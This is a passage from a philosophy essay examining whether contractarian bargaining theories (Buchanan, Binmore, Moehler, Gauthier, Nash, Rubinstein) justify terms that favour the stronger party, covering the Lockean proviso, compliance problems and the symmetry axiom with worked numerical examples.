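The third premise is true of some kinds of power and not of others, as the example of the concertmaster suggests. Hobbes would deny that it makes much difference between individuals, because he thinks nobody is safe in the state of nature. But suppose the premise holds, and that without a deal Ann can keep 40 units and Ben would have nothing.

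Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show only that Ann must get more than 40 and Ben more than zero, which leaves open how to divide the other 60. An equal split of the 100 meets both conditions, since it leaves Ann 10 units better off than no deal. So does a split that gives Ann 41 and Ben 59, even though Ben gets the larger share. The premises support the claim that just terms must leave each party above her fallback, but not that a party should get more the stronger she is, which is what the conclusion is usually taken to mean.

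The same gap appears in Buchanan's example. If A and B could divide their 22 units however they liked, the first contract could have given A anything between 10 and 20. An equal division would have left both better off than in anarchy, with A gaining 1 unit and B gaining 9. After the balance of power shifts, B still gets 7 units under the old contract, compared with 6 in anarchy. So B's fallback can't explain why A should give up 2 units. A has to expect B to hold out for more, which is a claim about how people bargain.

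Buchanan recognises that many agreements would improve on anarchy. He suggests that people may settle on one that is simple and obvious to everyone, such as a ban on all stealing. Equal division is also simple and obvious, so people could presumably settle on that instead.

The gap matters less when the surplus is larger. With 100 units to divide, a fallback of 60 for Ann rules out an equal split. If cooperation produced 1,000 units, the same fallback would rule out few divisions. The argument is therefore most informative about cases where at least one party has little to gain from cooperating.

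A contractarian might try to fill the gap by appealing to stability. If Ann gets 50, she will want to leave once her fallback rises by more than 10. If they split the surplus equally and she gets 70, either party's fallback could rise by 30 before that party wanted to leave. Someone who wants the agreement to survive unpredictable changes therefore has a reason to give Ann more than half. This seems to me the best way to get from the premises to something like the conclusion, though it supports only limited deference to power. It counts against Ann driving a hard bargain, since Ben would be quick to leave if he got only 5. The argument is also weaker when the parties have other reasons to stay, such as habit, enforcement or the belief that the terms are fair.

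### Binmore on choosing among stable rules

The economist Ken Binmore accepts that self-interest leaves many possibilities open, and treats fairness as the way to choose among them. In *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998), he defines a social contract as a set of behaviours in which nobody would gain by being the only one to change, so no outside authority has to enforce it. People who deal with one another indefinitely and care enough about the future can sustain a wide range of such contracts, because anyone who cheats can expect others to stop cooperating.

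People still need to coordinate on one arrangement. If Ann acts on a 70–30 split and Ben on an equal one, they may fight even though either split would have been stable. Binmore thinks that fairness norms evolved because they let groups settle on one arrangement without fighting. He argues that these norms share a structure, in which people ask what they would agree to if they didn't know which role they would have. This resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, but nobody in Binmore's theory has to stand by the result. If a coin toss gave Ann the better role, Ben could demand another toss. Binmore concludes that people will settle on terms that give everyone equal gains over the status quo, as measured by their culture's standard for comparing one person's gains with another's.

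Power affects the result through the status quo. If Ann starts with 40 and Ben with zero, and their culture counts a unit as worth the same to each, equal gains leave Ann with 70 and Ben with 30. Power can also affect the standard of comparison. Binmore expects this standard to adapt over time until the fairness norm recommends the same terms as Nash's rule and no longer has any moral effect of its own.

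This is a stronger defence than the compliance argument because it explains how the surplus gets divided. It is also a fair warning to reformers that their proposals will probably fail if they require people to act against their own incentives every day. But an equal split between Ann and Ben can be stable too, if they are patient enough and their culture teaches them to expect it. I don't think the theory alone can settle whether fairness norms drift towards the terms that power would have produced, which is a question about cultural evolution.

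In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, Basu likewise sees conventions as a way to coordinate on one of many stable outcomes, but adds that an efficient outcome may be oppressive. A society that exploits one group so thoroughly that it can extract nothing more may be Pareto efficient. Binmore could reply that no standard of fairness exists outside the norms people have evolved. That would rule out criticism based on an outside standard, but it would not give the exploited group a reason to think its treatment just.

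### Moehler on people who share no ideals

Michael Moehler makes a more modest claim for bargaining power in *Minimal Morality* (2018). He is concerned with societies where people disagree so deeply about morality that no shared ideal can settle their disputes. His theory applies shared moral ideals where they exist, and otherwise relies on an interest he thinks people still have in common, which is to cooperate peacefully over the long run.

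For these conflicts, Moehler adapts Nash's solution so that it protects everyone's basic needs when there are enough goods. Bargaining power affects the division above that level. Suppose Ben needs 35 units to live decently. Nash's rule would give him 30, but a guaranteed minimum would raise his share to 35 and leave Ann with 65. Ann has a prudential reason to accept the minimum, because people who cannot meet their basic needs have less to lose from a fight.

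Moehler avoids the worst results of Buchanan's theory without asking people to share an ideal of equality. It is also hard to see what an impartial theorist could offer someone who rejects the idea of justifying herself to others. But deep disagreement doesn't show that bargaining power is the only neutral way to divide what is left. Ann and Ben could split the 100 equally, or toss a coin for the part above their basic needs, and both might do better than if they fought. If Ann rejects these proposals because she expects to get more by bargaining, Moehler needs to explain why her expectation should carry more weight than Ben's. His explanation relies on Nash's assumptions about rational bargaining, including symmetry.

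Ann's reason to guarantee Ben's needs also depends on Ben being able to disturb the peace. If he could do nothing to her, she would have no prudential reason to protect him.

### Hampton's dilemma

Even if the parties gain enough to accept the terms, they may not keep them. Jean Hampton raised this problem for Hobbes in 1986. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she considered two explanations of the conflict that the contract is meant to end, and thought that people would not keep the contract under either. If passions such as greed and fear caused the conflict, people will still have those passions afterwards and will break the contract. If the conflict arose because each person rationally found it better to cheat, they will find it better to cheat on the contract too.

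The dilemma also weakens the compliance argument. According to the second premise, parties comply only if they do better than they would without an agreement, but doing better doesn't guarantee that they comply. In Buchanan's example of defection, both parties gain from the contract, yet A could gain three more units by breaking it while B kept it, and B could gain four in the same way. A larger share may make the strong more willing to sign, but it doesn't remove the temptation to break the contract for more. Terms that follow power therefore need further support, just as impartial terms do.

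Hobbes replied to the Fool, his name for someone who thinks it reasonable to break covenants when doing so benefits him. Hobbes argued that nobody can survive the state of nature without allies, and that anyone who openly breaks his word can keep allies only through their mistakes, which he can't reasonably count on. This may persuade someone who needs allies and is likely to get caught. But it gives a person strong enough to survive alone much less reason to keep covenants, even though that person would get the most from terms that follow power.

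Hobbes's other answer is a sovereign who punishes anyone who breaks a covenant. Haji (1989), in *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that setting up the sovereign seems to raise the same kind of problem, since people who can't trust one another to cooperate would have to cooperate to create one. He reports that Hampton disagreed, thinking that submitting to a sovereign would be rational for the people Hobbes describes, though their psychology would prevent it. Buchanan sees a further difficulty in that nobody has an obvious way to restrain the enforcer. And even a reliable enforcer could enforce an equal split as easily as one that favours Ann.

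Binmore has a better answer to the dilemma. People may come into conflict because they expect it from one another, though they would all prefer to cooperate if they expected others to. A convention can change those expectations without changing anyone's motives, and repeated dealings then give each person a reason to keep to it.

This works less well when the dealings have a known end. Basu notes that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma then breaks down because everyone will cheat in the last round, so nothing deters cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start. It may also fail in large groups because, as Buchanan points out, one person's cheating then has little effect on how the others behave. It also gives someone no reason to cooperate if she is powerful enough not to care whether others stop cooperating with her.

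Moehler's parties already want lasting peace, so either half of the dilemma is less likely to apply to them. But this desire must outweigh the gains from cheating, and Moehler can't assume that it does for everyone who might be tempted to cheat. Gauthier instead proposed that rational people would train themselves to keep fair agreements with others who do the same. Moehler criticised this proposal for building morality into rationality.

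Hampton concluded that people who value cooperation only for what they get out of it would probably fail to sustain it, and that they also need some natural inclination towards morality. She still agreed with Gauthier that moral rules must serve each person's interests, because this limits how much anyone can be asked to sacrifice for others.

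## Gauthier's bargain without coercion

Hobbes relied on a sovereign because he did not trust people to keep agreements. Gauthier argued in *Morals by agreement* (1986) that rational people would keep fair agreements for their own reasons, provided nobody came to the bargain with gains taken from the others. He therefore has to explain why a self-interested person would keep an agreement she could profit from breaking, and why she would give up the advantages of force before the bargaining starts.

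### Keeping agreements that one could break

Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, describes several factories that can release their waste into the air for free. Each saves money by polluting, whatever the others do, but the smoke may cost them more in total than clean disposal would. They could all gain from an agreement to stop if the factories that benefit most from clean air compensated any that would otherwise lose. Yet each factory would gain even more by polluting while the others kept the agreement.

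Gauthier's solution is for people to become "constrained maximisers". A constrained maximiser follows a joint plan if she would do better when everyone follows it than when everyone acts separately, if it gives her roughly what a fair bargain would, and if she expects to gain from it given how many of the others are likely to keep to it. She looks after herself among cheats but keeps her word among people like her, even if the other party has already done their part and nobody would find out that she had cheated.

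This benefits her only if other people can tell what she is like. If they couldn't, a cheat would get the same opportunities and exploit them. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that they have a reasonably good chance of recognising one another's dispositions (Koons, 1994, *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*).

Constrained maximisers do better than cheats only if they recognise one another and detect cheats often enough. Suppose two people who cooperate get 2 each, two who don't get 1 each, and someone who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the victim with nothing. Half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise one another and cooperate 80% of the time, but mistake a cheat for one of themselves 20% of the time. On average, a constrained maximiser then gets 1.3 and a cheat gets 1.2. If cheats could fool them 30% of the time, cheats would do better,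 averaging 1.3 to the constrained maximisers' 1.25.

With these payoffs, constraint pays when

p/q > 1 + 1/r,

where p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, q is the chance that a cheat fools one of them, and r is their share of the population. When r is a half, p must be more than three times q. When r is a tenth, it must be more than eleven times q. So people have a fairly good reason to stay constrained if most others already are, but a much weaker reason to be among the first. A gifted liar has less reason than anyone else.

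Even if the disposition benefits the person who has it, the acts it leads to may not be rational. A shopkeeper whose temper would make him chase an armed robber may lose less to theft, but that doesn't make the chase sensible. Gauthier thinks agreements are different because people can gain from a bargain only if they can expect one another to keep it. He concludes that keeping a bargain must be as rational as making it.

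Another problem is that no bargain takes place. Gauthier asks what people would have agreed to, but Ann would have agreed to countless things in some situation or other. She would have promised to wear a hat every Tuesday if a stranger had offered her a fortune to do it, but nobody did, so she has no reason to wear one. Gauthier has to show why his imagined bargain matters to her when so many others don't, and much of his case depends on where the bargaining starts.

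### What the parties may bring

In 1979 Gauthier had no account of the starting point for bargaining that he thought rational choice could support. He imagined a planet with two islands. The Purple People on one have a prosperous and just society, while the Green People on the other live in squalor and have nearly exhausted their resources. The Purples could kill all the Greens without risking serious retaliation. A party of Purple "Hobbists" argues that they should do so and take what the Greens have left, because this is what would happen without an agreement and the Purples have no reason to make one.

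Gauthier thought this would be wrong even if the Purples cared nothing for the Greens. But he admitted he had no defence against the Hobbists without "something akin to" a Lockean proviso, and he placed the proviso outside the part of morality he had derived from rational choice.

By 1986 Gauthier believed that rational people would accept the proviso for themselves. It forbids people to better their own situation by worsening someone else's. He takes the idea from Robert Nozick's reading of Locke, who let people appropriate things if they left enough, and as good, for others. Ann worsens Ben's situation if she leaves him worse off than he would have been if he had never had anything to do with her. If she burns his crops so that she can sell her own for more, she violates the proviso. If she refuses to sell him food, she doesn't, because he would have been just as hungry if she had never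 existed. Gauthier also lets people worsen someone else's situation when they must do so to avoid worsening their own.

The proviso gives each person rights over their own body and over property acquired without taking advantage of others. These rights determine the initial bargaining position. Gauthier uses this position instead of Buchanan's natural distribution or Harsanyi's baseline, which depends on the parties' threats, as in Nash's 1953 model. On Buchanan's island, skill at stealing got a man some of his neighbour's goods, but the proviso gives him no right to them.

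### Minimax relative concession

From this position, as Gauthier describes the bargain, the parties first make claims and then offer concessions until they can agree on a joint plan. Each claims her ideal, the most she could get without leaving anyone else below their fallback. Her relative concession is

(ideal − received) / (ideal − fallback).

The fraction is 0 if she gets her ideal and 1 if she gets only her fallback. The rule of minimax relative concession selects the agreement that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible.

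In the 1979 paper, Gauthier defends the rule by asking how much a rational person would concede. There can be no agreement unless someone concedes at least the minimax amount. If it is rational for one person to refuse to concede that much, it is rational for everyone, and nobody gains anything. So each person should be willing to concede the minimax amount, but has no reason to concede more, because they can reach agreement without it. This argument assumes that whatever is rational for one bargainer is rational for all. John Thrasher has criticised this symmetry assumption, and Johanna Thoma has defended it.

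When two parties bargain over a standard feasible set, Gauthier's rule makes their relative concessions equal and selects the same agreement as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. On a graph, that solution lies where the frontier of feasible agreements meets a straight line from the disagreement point to the point where both parties would get their ideals. With more people, equal concessions may leave possible gains unrealized, and some people can then concede less than others under the rule.

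Under Gauthier's rule, lowering a party's ideal, the most she could get, can lower what she does get. In the earlier example, where Ben could receive $10 for every dollar Ann gave up, capping his winnings at $50 made no difference under Nash's rule, which still gave him $50. With the same cap, Gauthier's rule gives him about $33.

A more complicated case shows how Gauthier's rule treats coercion. Suppose Ann and Ben can reach any point on the lines joining (0, 60), (60, 40) and (100, 0), with Ann's payoff first. Ann gains three units for every unit Ben gives up until she has 60, and one unit after that. If both fallbacks are zero, Ann's ideal is 100 and Ben's is 60. Gauthier's rule gives Ann 62.5 and Ben 37.5, so each concedes 37.5% of their own ideal. Nash's rule gives them 60 and 40, the point where the two lines meet.

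Now suppose Ann seized some of Ben's goods before the talks and would have 40 if the talks failed. For simplicity, assume that Ben would have used up the goods by then if he had kept them, so his fallback is zero either way, and that the feasible agreements are the same as before.

| Baseline | Gauthier's rule | Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (62.5, 37.5) | (60, 40) |
| (40, 0) | (73.75, 26.25) | (70, 30) |

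Without the proviso, Ann would gain 11.25 from the seizure under Gauthier's rule, slightly more than the 10 she gains under Nash's. Under Gauthier's rule, the seizure raises her fallback and also lowers Ben's ideal from 60 to about 46.7, because he can no longer claim anything that would leave her with less than 40.

The proviso removes the difference by returning the baseline to (0, 0). If Ben would still have had the goods and got 40 from them without a deal, the baseline would be (0, 40), and Ann would get 30 and Ben 50.

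### Masters and slaves

Gauthier's main argument that coerced terms will not last uses the example of a society of masters and slaves. The masters pay for guards and the slaves suffer beatings, so both sides could gain if the slaves agreed to serve voluntarily and the masters put away their whips. But once the whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving.

For instance, a master might get 50 units from a slave's work after paying the guards, while the slave is left with 10. Without the guards and the beatings, they would have 80 to share, and splitting the gain of 20 equally would give the master 60 and the slave 20. But if the slave could earn 40 by working for himself, he would accept 20 only while the alternative was 10. Once the master dismissed the guards, the slave could leave and earn 40.

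The argument works if the master cannot bring the guards back. If he keeps them within call, the slave still has to compare 20 with 10, and he may serve for a long time. Gauthier doesn't deny this, but he argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology. Coercive terms can last, as they did for centuries in many slave societies. The case shows only that people held in place by force have no reason of their own to keep the terms once the force is gone, and that a master who wants voluntary service has to offer terms that would appeal to a free person.

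### Why leave out threats?

A master gains from his slaves' work even if he never bargains with them, but carrying out a threat would usually make the party who made it worse off. Gauthier gives two reasons for leaving such threats out of the baseline.

Gauthier first argues that people would not carry out their threats if the talks failed, since they would only be hurting themselves. This is the credibility problem again, but it is an odd argument for him to use, because his constrained maximisers can commit themselves to keeping agreements they could profitably break. If they can do that, they can presumably also commit themselves to carrying out threats.

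His second argument is that threats endanger everyone, so rational people would commit themselves not to use them against others who had made the same commitment. This is more convincing, at least when the parties are equally strong. If Ann and Ben can both make the same threat, neither gains an advantage, and both risk having to carry it out. But if only Ann can make the threat, a ban would take away her threat advantage. She might support a ban if she didn't know which of them would be stronger, but Gauthier's parties do know this.

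### Two refusals on an island

The same difficulty affects the rest of the proviso. In a case adapted from one of Gauthier's, two men called Big and Little are stranded on an island with fruit worth 10 units. Big is stronger and takes all of it. He then beats Little until Little grows him a garden worth another 5. Suppose the beatings reduce Big's total by 1, so that he has 14. Little has −4, where zero is what he would have if Big took the fruit and then left him alone.

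Suppose also that if the two men worked together willingly, they would have 20 units to divide between them however they liked. If they start from the beatings, Gauthier's rule gives Big 19 and Little 1. If they start from Big having the fruit and leaving Little alone, the rule gives Big 15 and Little 5. Both men do better under either agreement than they do with the beatings.

Gauthier's proviso lets Big take the fruit, because he would have had all 10 units if Little had not been there, but it does not let him count what he gained from the beatings. Little should therefore refuse 19–1 and hold out for 15–5. But Big could just as well refuse 15–5 and hold out for 19–1, and if both have committed themselves to refusing, the beatings go on. Gauthier therefore needs to explain why Little's refusal is more rational than Big's.

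One reply is that people who accept bad terms invite more of them. Gauthier calls people "broadly compliant" if they cooperate whenever that is better for them than not cooperating, and "narrowly compliant" if they insist on at least a fair share. If Big knows that Little would accept anything better than a beating, he has no reason to offer 5. But Koons reports Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman's objection that, in a large society, broadly compliant people can free-ride on the narrowly compliant, whose refusals keep greedy people in check. The broadly compliant get fair terms from most people and can still deal with the greedy ones when it suits them, so each person has an incentive to become less strict.

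Koons suggests that narrowly compliant people should also refuse to cooperate with anyone who isn't narrowly compliant in the same demanding sense. If enough people do this, nobody gains by relaxing their standards. But the same strategy would sustain other standards too. If everyone insisted on terms calculated from a coercive baseline, a person who insisted on the proviso would find nobody to cooperate with. Koons therefore treats the choice of a standard as a coordination problem, in which two people might get 3 and 2 under one idea of fairness, 2 and 3 under another, and nothing if they insist on different ones. Big and Little face much the same problem, and nobody else is on the island to shun Big for being greedy.

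A better reply is that a coercive baseline encourages people to prey on one another before they bargain. In Koons's example, two people get 3 each if neither preys on the other. If the bargain rewards predation, a person who preys alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, so both prey and end up with 2 each. Under the proviso, predation gains them nothing, and they can keep 3 each. Even the strong therefore have a reason to want the proviso, if they too expect to suffer from predation.

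Koons nevertheless thinks the argument fails, because a society could base its terms on how people would do in an imaginary state of nature, given their natural strength but ignoring anything they had spent on weapons or defences. Nobody would then gain by attacking anyone, and Big could claim credit for being able to beat Little without having done it. A society can therefore refuse to reward violence, because predation is wasteful, and still take account of who would win.

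If there were more people on the island, the weak might combine. Koons describes two productive people and a third who is strong but not very productive. Because the two are stronger together than he is, they could confine him and so insist on a baseline without coercion. This would not help Little, who is on his own.

Little's refusal is easier to defend as fair than Big's, but none of this makes it more rational in Gauthier's sense. Under 15–5, Big loses only what he could get by beating Little, and he still does better than he would if Little weren't there. Under 19–1, he profits from having made Little worse off. Most people would find that a good reason to side with Little, but Big doesn't have to care unless he already accepts something like the proviso.

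Little may not even be able to sustain his refusal. If the beatings left Big with 16 instead of 14, he would have no reason to accept 15, however long Little held out. In such cases Gauthier advises acquiescing for the time being, which he distinguishes from complying with a fair agreement. He concedes that people with better technology can often put others in this position. His argument for the proviso assumes that the parties are equally rational, and he treats a large technological advantage as a departure from that equality. The proviso therefore has the least support when one party has such an advantage, which is when the other party most needs it.

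The exception for protecting one's own situation causes another problem. Suppose the island would have grown 20 units of fruit if Big had been alone on it. Then 14 units would still leave him worse off than if Little had never existed, so it isn't clear that the proviso would forbid the beatings.

### The power that remains

Even if everyone accepts the proviso, bargaining strength still affects the terms, because Ann may count the 40 units from her own garden. Gauthier's rule, like Nash's, then gives her 70 of the 100, whether she owes the 40 to hard work, talent or good soil. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls the theory a partial account of distributive justice because it covers only the cooperative surplus. Ann keeps anything she could have produced alone, however little Ben has.

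Ann's share also depends on how useful she is to others. According to Koons, Gauthier later made explicit that nobody may claim so much that the others would do better to cooperate without her. If Ben and a third person, Cal, could produce 80 units together, and Ann's help would raise this to 100, she can claim at most 20. If nobody could produce anything without her, she could claim nearly everything. Koons argues that in a large society people would end up with close to what their own participation adds, so the choice of baseline would matter less and less. Physical strength would then be less important, but people whose work others could easily replace would do badly, and those who could add nothing would do worse.

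People can also gain bargaining power by organising. In one of Koons's examples, three people who bargain separately get 2 each. If two of them first form a bloc that can manage without the third, they get 3 each under the same rule and he gets 1.5. They have not threatened him or taken anything, and he is still better off than he would be without them, so he has no ground for complaint under the proviso. Koons thinks a tyranny of the majority could be rational in this way. Smaller groups could do the same. For example, a ruler could make terms first with a few supporters, then with an army, and finally with everyone else.

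### The 2013 revision

*David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) reports that by 1993 Gauthier had abandoned several main points of this theory, though he still thought morality could rest on rational agreement. In essays published in 2013 he went further and rejected the idea that rational people are maximisers. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his collection *Rational Deliberation* quotes him as calling that orthodox theory "mistaken".

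Gauthier (2013), in *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, argues that people should instead cooperate in bringing about an agreed outcome that is Pareto efficient, even when some other action would be their best reply to what everyone else is doing. He no longer describes the problem as one of bargaining. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he now calculates each person's proportionate gain,

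(received − cooperative minimum) / (cooperative maximum − cooperative minimum),

where the minimum is what she gets with none of the benefits of cooperation and the maximum is what she gets with all of them. The rule, maximin proportionate gain, selects the outcome in which the smallest of these fractions is as large as possible.

If the minimum is the old fallback and the maximum is the old ideal, this selects the same outcome as before, because the shares of her possible gain that a person receives and concedes always add to one. Gauthier pointed this out in 1979 about an earlier version of the rule. Starting from (0, 0), Ann and Ben each get 62.5% of their possible gain, which is again 62.5 units for her and 37.5 for him. If the minimum includes the 40 that Ann seized, she still gets 73.75.

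The revision helps with compliance. If being rational means acting on fair and efficient plans with others who do the same, a rational person no longer has to ask whether to keep to such a plan when she could gain by cheating. But someone who wants as much as possible for herself can still ask why she should be rational in this sense.

It doesn't help Little. Both 19–1 and 15–5 are Pareto efficient, so the choice between them depends on what Big would have without the benefits of cooperation. Big can answer that he got his 14 units through Little's obedience, without any cooperation. Gauthier still needs the proviso, or something that has the same effect, to rule this out.

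Uzan-Milofsky had already made a similar criticism of Gauthier's work from the 1990s, in which agents leave the state of nature by learning to pursue mutual advantage instead of their own. She argues that this assumption in effect gives the bargainers equal power, and puts morality in at the start instead of deriving it from reason. The criticism seems to apply to the 2013 version too, because Gauthier's account of rationality already includes the restraint that stops cooperators from pressing an advantage like Big's.

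## Whether rationality makes bargainers equal

Gauthier's case for his rule assumed that if a concession is rational for one bargainer, it is rational for the others too. Nash made a similar assumption when he included symmetry among his axioms. Contractarians who use either rule need this assumption to follow from rationality alone, because they want to persuade someone who doesn't yet accept that people are morally equal.

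### What symmetry requires

A bargaining problem is symmetric if the two parties have equal fallbacks and swapping their payoffs in any feasible agreement gives another feasible agreement. For example, if Ann could get 80 while Ben gets 20, then Ben could get 80 while Ann gets 20. The symmetry axiom requires equal payoffs in such a problem.

The axiom doesn't equalise unequal positions. When Ann can keep 40 without a deal, Nash's rule gives her 70 and Ben 30. This split is compatible with the axiom because Ben would get 70 if he, rather than Ann, could keep the 40. The rule treats them alike in the sense that whoever has the better fallback gets the larger share.

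Symmetry also does not determine which rule to use when positions differ. In *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, Bruner (2018) compares Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with an egalitarian rule that gives both parties the same gain over their fallbacks. He measures the gains in units of a resource so that he can compare them. All three rules give equal shares when the positions are identical. But in the earlier example, where Nash's rule gave Ann 60 and Ben 40 and Gauthier's gave them 62.5 and 37.5, the egalitarian rule would give each 45.

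### Eighty dollars and twenty

Harsanyi defended symmetry by arguing that no rational bargainer expects a rational opponent to concede more than he himself would in the opponent's place. In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry*, first published in 1959, Schelling (1980) imagines two people who can share $100 as soon as they agree how to divide it. They readily settle on $80 for A and $20 for B. Both were sure of this outcome beforehand, and each knew that the other was sure.

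It is hard to say what mistake B has made. All his beliefs were true, and if he had held out for $50 against someone equally determined to get $80, he would have got nothing. Perhaps both saw the figures on a blackboard, or heard that another pair had split the money that way. This may be an odd reason to accept $20, but we can't call B irrational unless we have already defined rationality to include symmetry.

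One might object that two people could never converge on 80–20 by reasoning alone, since there are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest cent if each person gets something. Schelling agrees that they need a clue they can both recognise. An equal split is an excellent clue when they have nothing else to go on, but his experiments showed that people can also coordinate using details unrelated to the payoffs. How often people follow symmetry rather than these other clues is an empirical question.

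The procedure can also favour one side. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 separate objects, and they get them only if their offers are compatible when a bell rings at midnight. At the last moment when they can change their offers, neither will know what the other is about to do. If A has already listed the 80 objects he wants, his list may be the only proposal they can both aim for, and B may have to go along with it.

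Or suppose the room has a turnstile that lets people leave but not return. Whoever records a demand for $80 and leaves first forces the other to choose between $20 and nothing. If a coin toss decided who started nearer the turnstile, A and B would have the same chance of winning but would still end up with unequal shares.

I think these cases refute the claim that an unequal split must involve an error by one of the parties. Schelling largely accepts the weaker claim that rational people will probably divide the money equally when nothing distinguishes them, and these cases don't refute it.

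### Thrasher's dilemma

In 2014 the philosopher John Thrasher argued that symmetry is a substantive constraint on the agreement and does not follow from rationality. He used this point against contractarian theories of justice, both Gauthier's and those based on Nash's rule. Before Nash added uncertainty to his own model, many pairs of demands were stable, and nearly all of them were unequal.

Thrasher discusses a counterexample to the claim that equally rational people with the same information must make the same choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is travelling to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit, and either man can get off at Canterbury instead. Moriarty wants to choose the same station as Holmes, and Holmes wants to choose a different one. If equally rational people always chose alike, Moriarty would catch him every time.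 Holmes could work this out and go to the other station, but then Moriarty could work that out too. The example refutes the general claim but leaves open whether something like it holds in bargaining, where both parties want to reach an agreement.

Thrasher's argument leaves contractarians with a dilemma. If they give up symmetry, they no longer have a unique answer, because rationality alone doesn't determine which of the many splits that benefit both parties to choose. If they keep symmetry, they have to justify it, and the obvious justification is that Ann and Ben count equally. But this is a moral premise, and contractarians wanted to start without one.

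Some contractarians might accept the first option and leave the rest to convention, much as Binmore does. Bruner reports that in Brian Skyrms's evolutionary models, where two people each demand 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10, an even split is the likely outcome. This may help explain why people so often divide things equally, but it doesn't show that someone who refuses to do so is irrational.

The result is also less clear when people follow rules that apply to many different problems. Bruner imagines a population in which everyone uses the same rule, and asks whether a newcomer with a different one could do better. The newcomer can't, because when the two rules conflict, both parties get only their fallbacks. This is true whether the population uses the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule, or a utilitarian rule that maximises the total gain. Which rule spreads depends largely on how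 many people use each one at the start. The evolutionary result also depends on what people do when their rules conflict. If they can narrow the options and try again, the utilitarian rule is more stable than the others.

A contractarian could also admit that symmetry is an assumption and defend it as a useful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes social contract theories as models that represent our reasons for endorsing and complying with rules. Symmetry could belong in such a model if people have a reason to treat those in identical positions alike. Most people probably have such a reason, but a moral sceptic may not.

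### Thoma's reply

Johanna Thoma replied in 2015 that contractarians can derive symmetry without moral premises if we understand their question correctly. They ask what rational, self-interested people would agree on if they deliberated about how to organise their society. The question doesn't specify a bargaining procedure, so the parties have to choose one themselves. Schelling's bell and turnstile would then be part of the bargain only if the parties agreed to them.

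Thoma makes a similar point about Robert Sugden's objection that Gauthier isn't entitled to assume a unique solution. She thinks the objection relies on a fixed end to the talks and overlooks Gauthier's remark, made almost in passing, that bargaining is free of costs.

Her derivation concerns what the parties must believe when they reach an agreement. Suppose Ann and Ben are in identical positions and are about to agree that Ann gets 60 and Ben gets 40. Ben should settle for 40 only if he thinks he can't get more by continuing to talk. But he has the same evidence about Ann as she has about him, and he can hold out for as long as she can. Anything that made her insistence on 60 credible would make his credible too, and only an equal split avoids this conflict.

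This argument assumes that Ann and Ben are equally rational, that they know this about each other, and that neither has an advantage in the talks. It does not assume that they deserve equal shares. If they had both seen 60–40 on a blackboard and each expected the other to follow it, their evidence would no longer be symmetrical. A contractarian can reasonably reply that the imagined bargain excludes such cues, but then the result applies only to people with no shared history or customs to guide them.

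Thoma also acknowledges that she describes what the parties believe when they agree but doesn't explain how their beliefs come to match or show that they could match on only one division. So even if her argument succeeds, it answers only part of Thrasher's challenge. It gives contractarians symmetry but doesn't show that every bargaining problem has a unique rational solution.

### When one party can wait

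Ann and Ben may be equally rational but differ in how much they lose by waiting. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) considers two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts the other's offer. In the version economists use most, each party has a discount factor, which is the fraction of a share's value that remains after a delay of one round. If Ann's is 0.95, she values 95 units now as much as 100 in the next round.

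Let x be the share Ann keeps when she proposes, and y the share Ben keeps when he does. Ben will accept Ann's offer if it is worth at least as much to him as waiting for y, so she offers him δ₂y, where δ₂ is his discount factor. By the same reasoning, he offers her δ₁x. This gives

x = 1 − δ₂y and y = 1 − δ₁x,

and therefore

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If Ann proposes first and the discount factors are 0.95 for her and 0.90 for Ben, she gets 0.10/0.145, or about 69%. Ben accepts at once, so neither has to wait. The table shows how Ann's share depends on the discount factors and on who proposes first.

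| Ann's discount factor | Ben's discount factor | Ann's share if she proposes first | Ann's share if Ben proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 69% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 34% | 31% |

Small differences in how much the parties lose by waiting can matter even more. In another version of the model, each party loses a fixed amount with each round of delay. Rubinstein shows that if Ann proposes first and loses even slightly less per round than Ben, she gets the whole pie.

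Nobody in these models makes an error or threatens to do something they would not do. Ben may be impatient because he is hungry, which doesn't make him less rational than Ann. Whether the result violates symmetry depends on what we include in a party's position. If we include only the possible shares and the fallbacks, Ann and Ben are in identical positions but get unequal payoffs, which violates symmetry. If we also include patience, their positions differ, so symmetry doesn't apply. But the more differences we include, the fewer real cases the axiom covers.

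Thoma has a good answer to the advantage of going first, which is that Ben has no reason to agree to a procedure that gives Ann this advantage when they could easily choose another. In Rasmusen's model of toughness, for example, neither party moves first. Whoever has the larger share would lose more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. When Rasmusen replaces breakdown with delay, two identical parties still split the surplus exactly in half.

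Her answer to differences in patience is less convincing. If the parties lose nothing by bargaining, patience can't matter, but it can still matter as the loss from delay approaches zero. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of Ben's share by twice the percentage that it reduces Ann's. As the rounds get shorter and both discount factors approach 1, Ann's share approaches two thirds, not a half. If both factors are exactly 1, the formula becomes 0/0, and any division can be stable. So assuming that bargaining involves no loss removes Ann's advantage without showing that rational parties would disregard it.

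Nash's and Gauthier's rules both take account of the parties' attitudes to risk, and a preference for getting things sooner seems no less a part of what a person wants. A contractarian could still exclude impatience from an imagined agreement about justice, on the ground that it belongs to real negotiations, but would need a reason for thinking that advantages from attitudes to risk are fair and advantages from patience are not.

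### What utilities leave out

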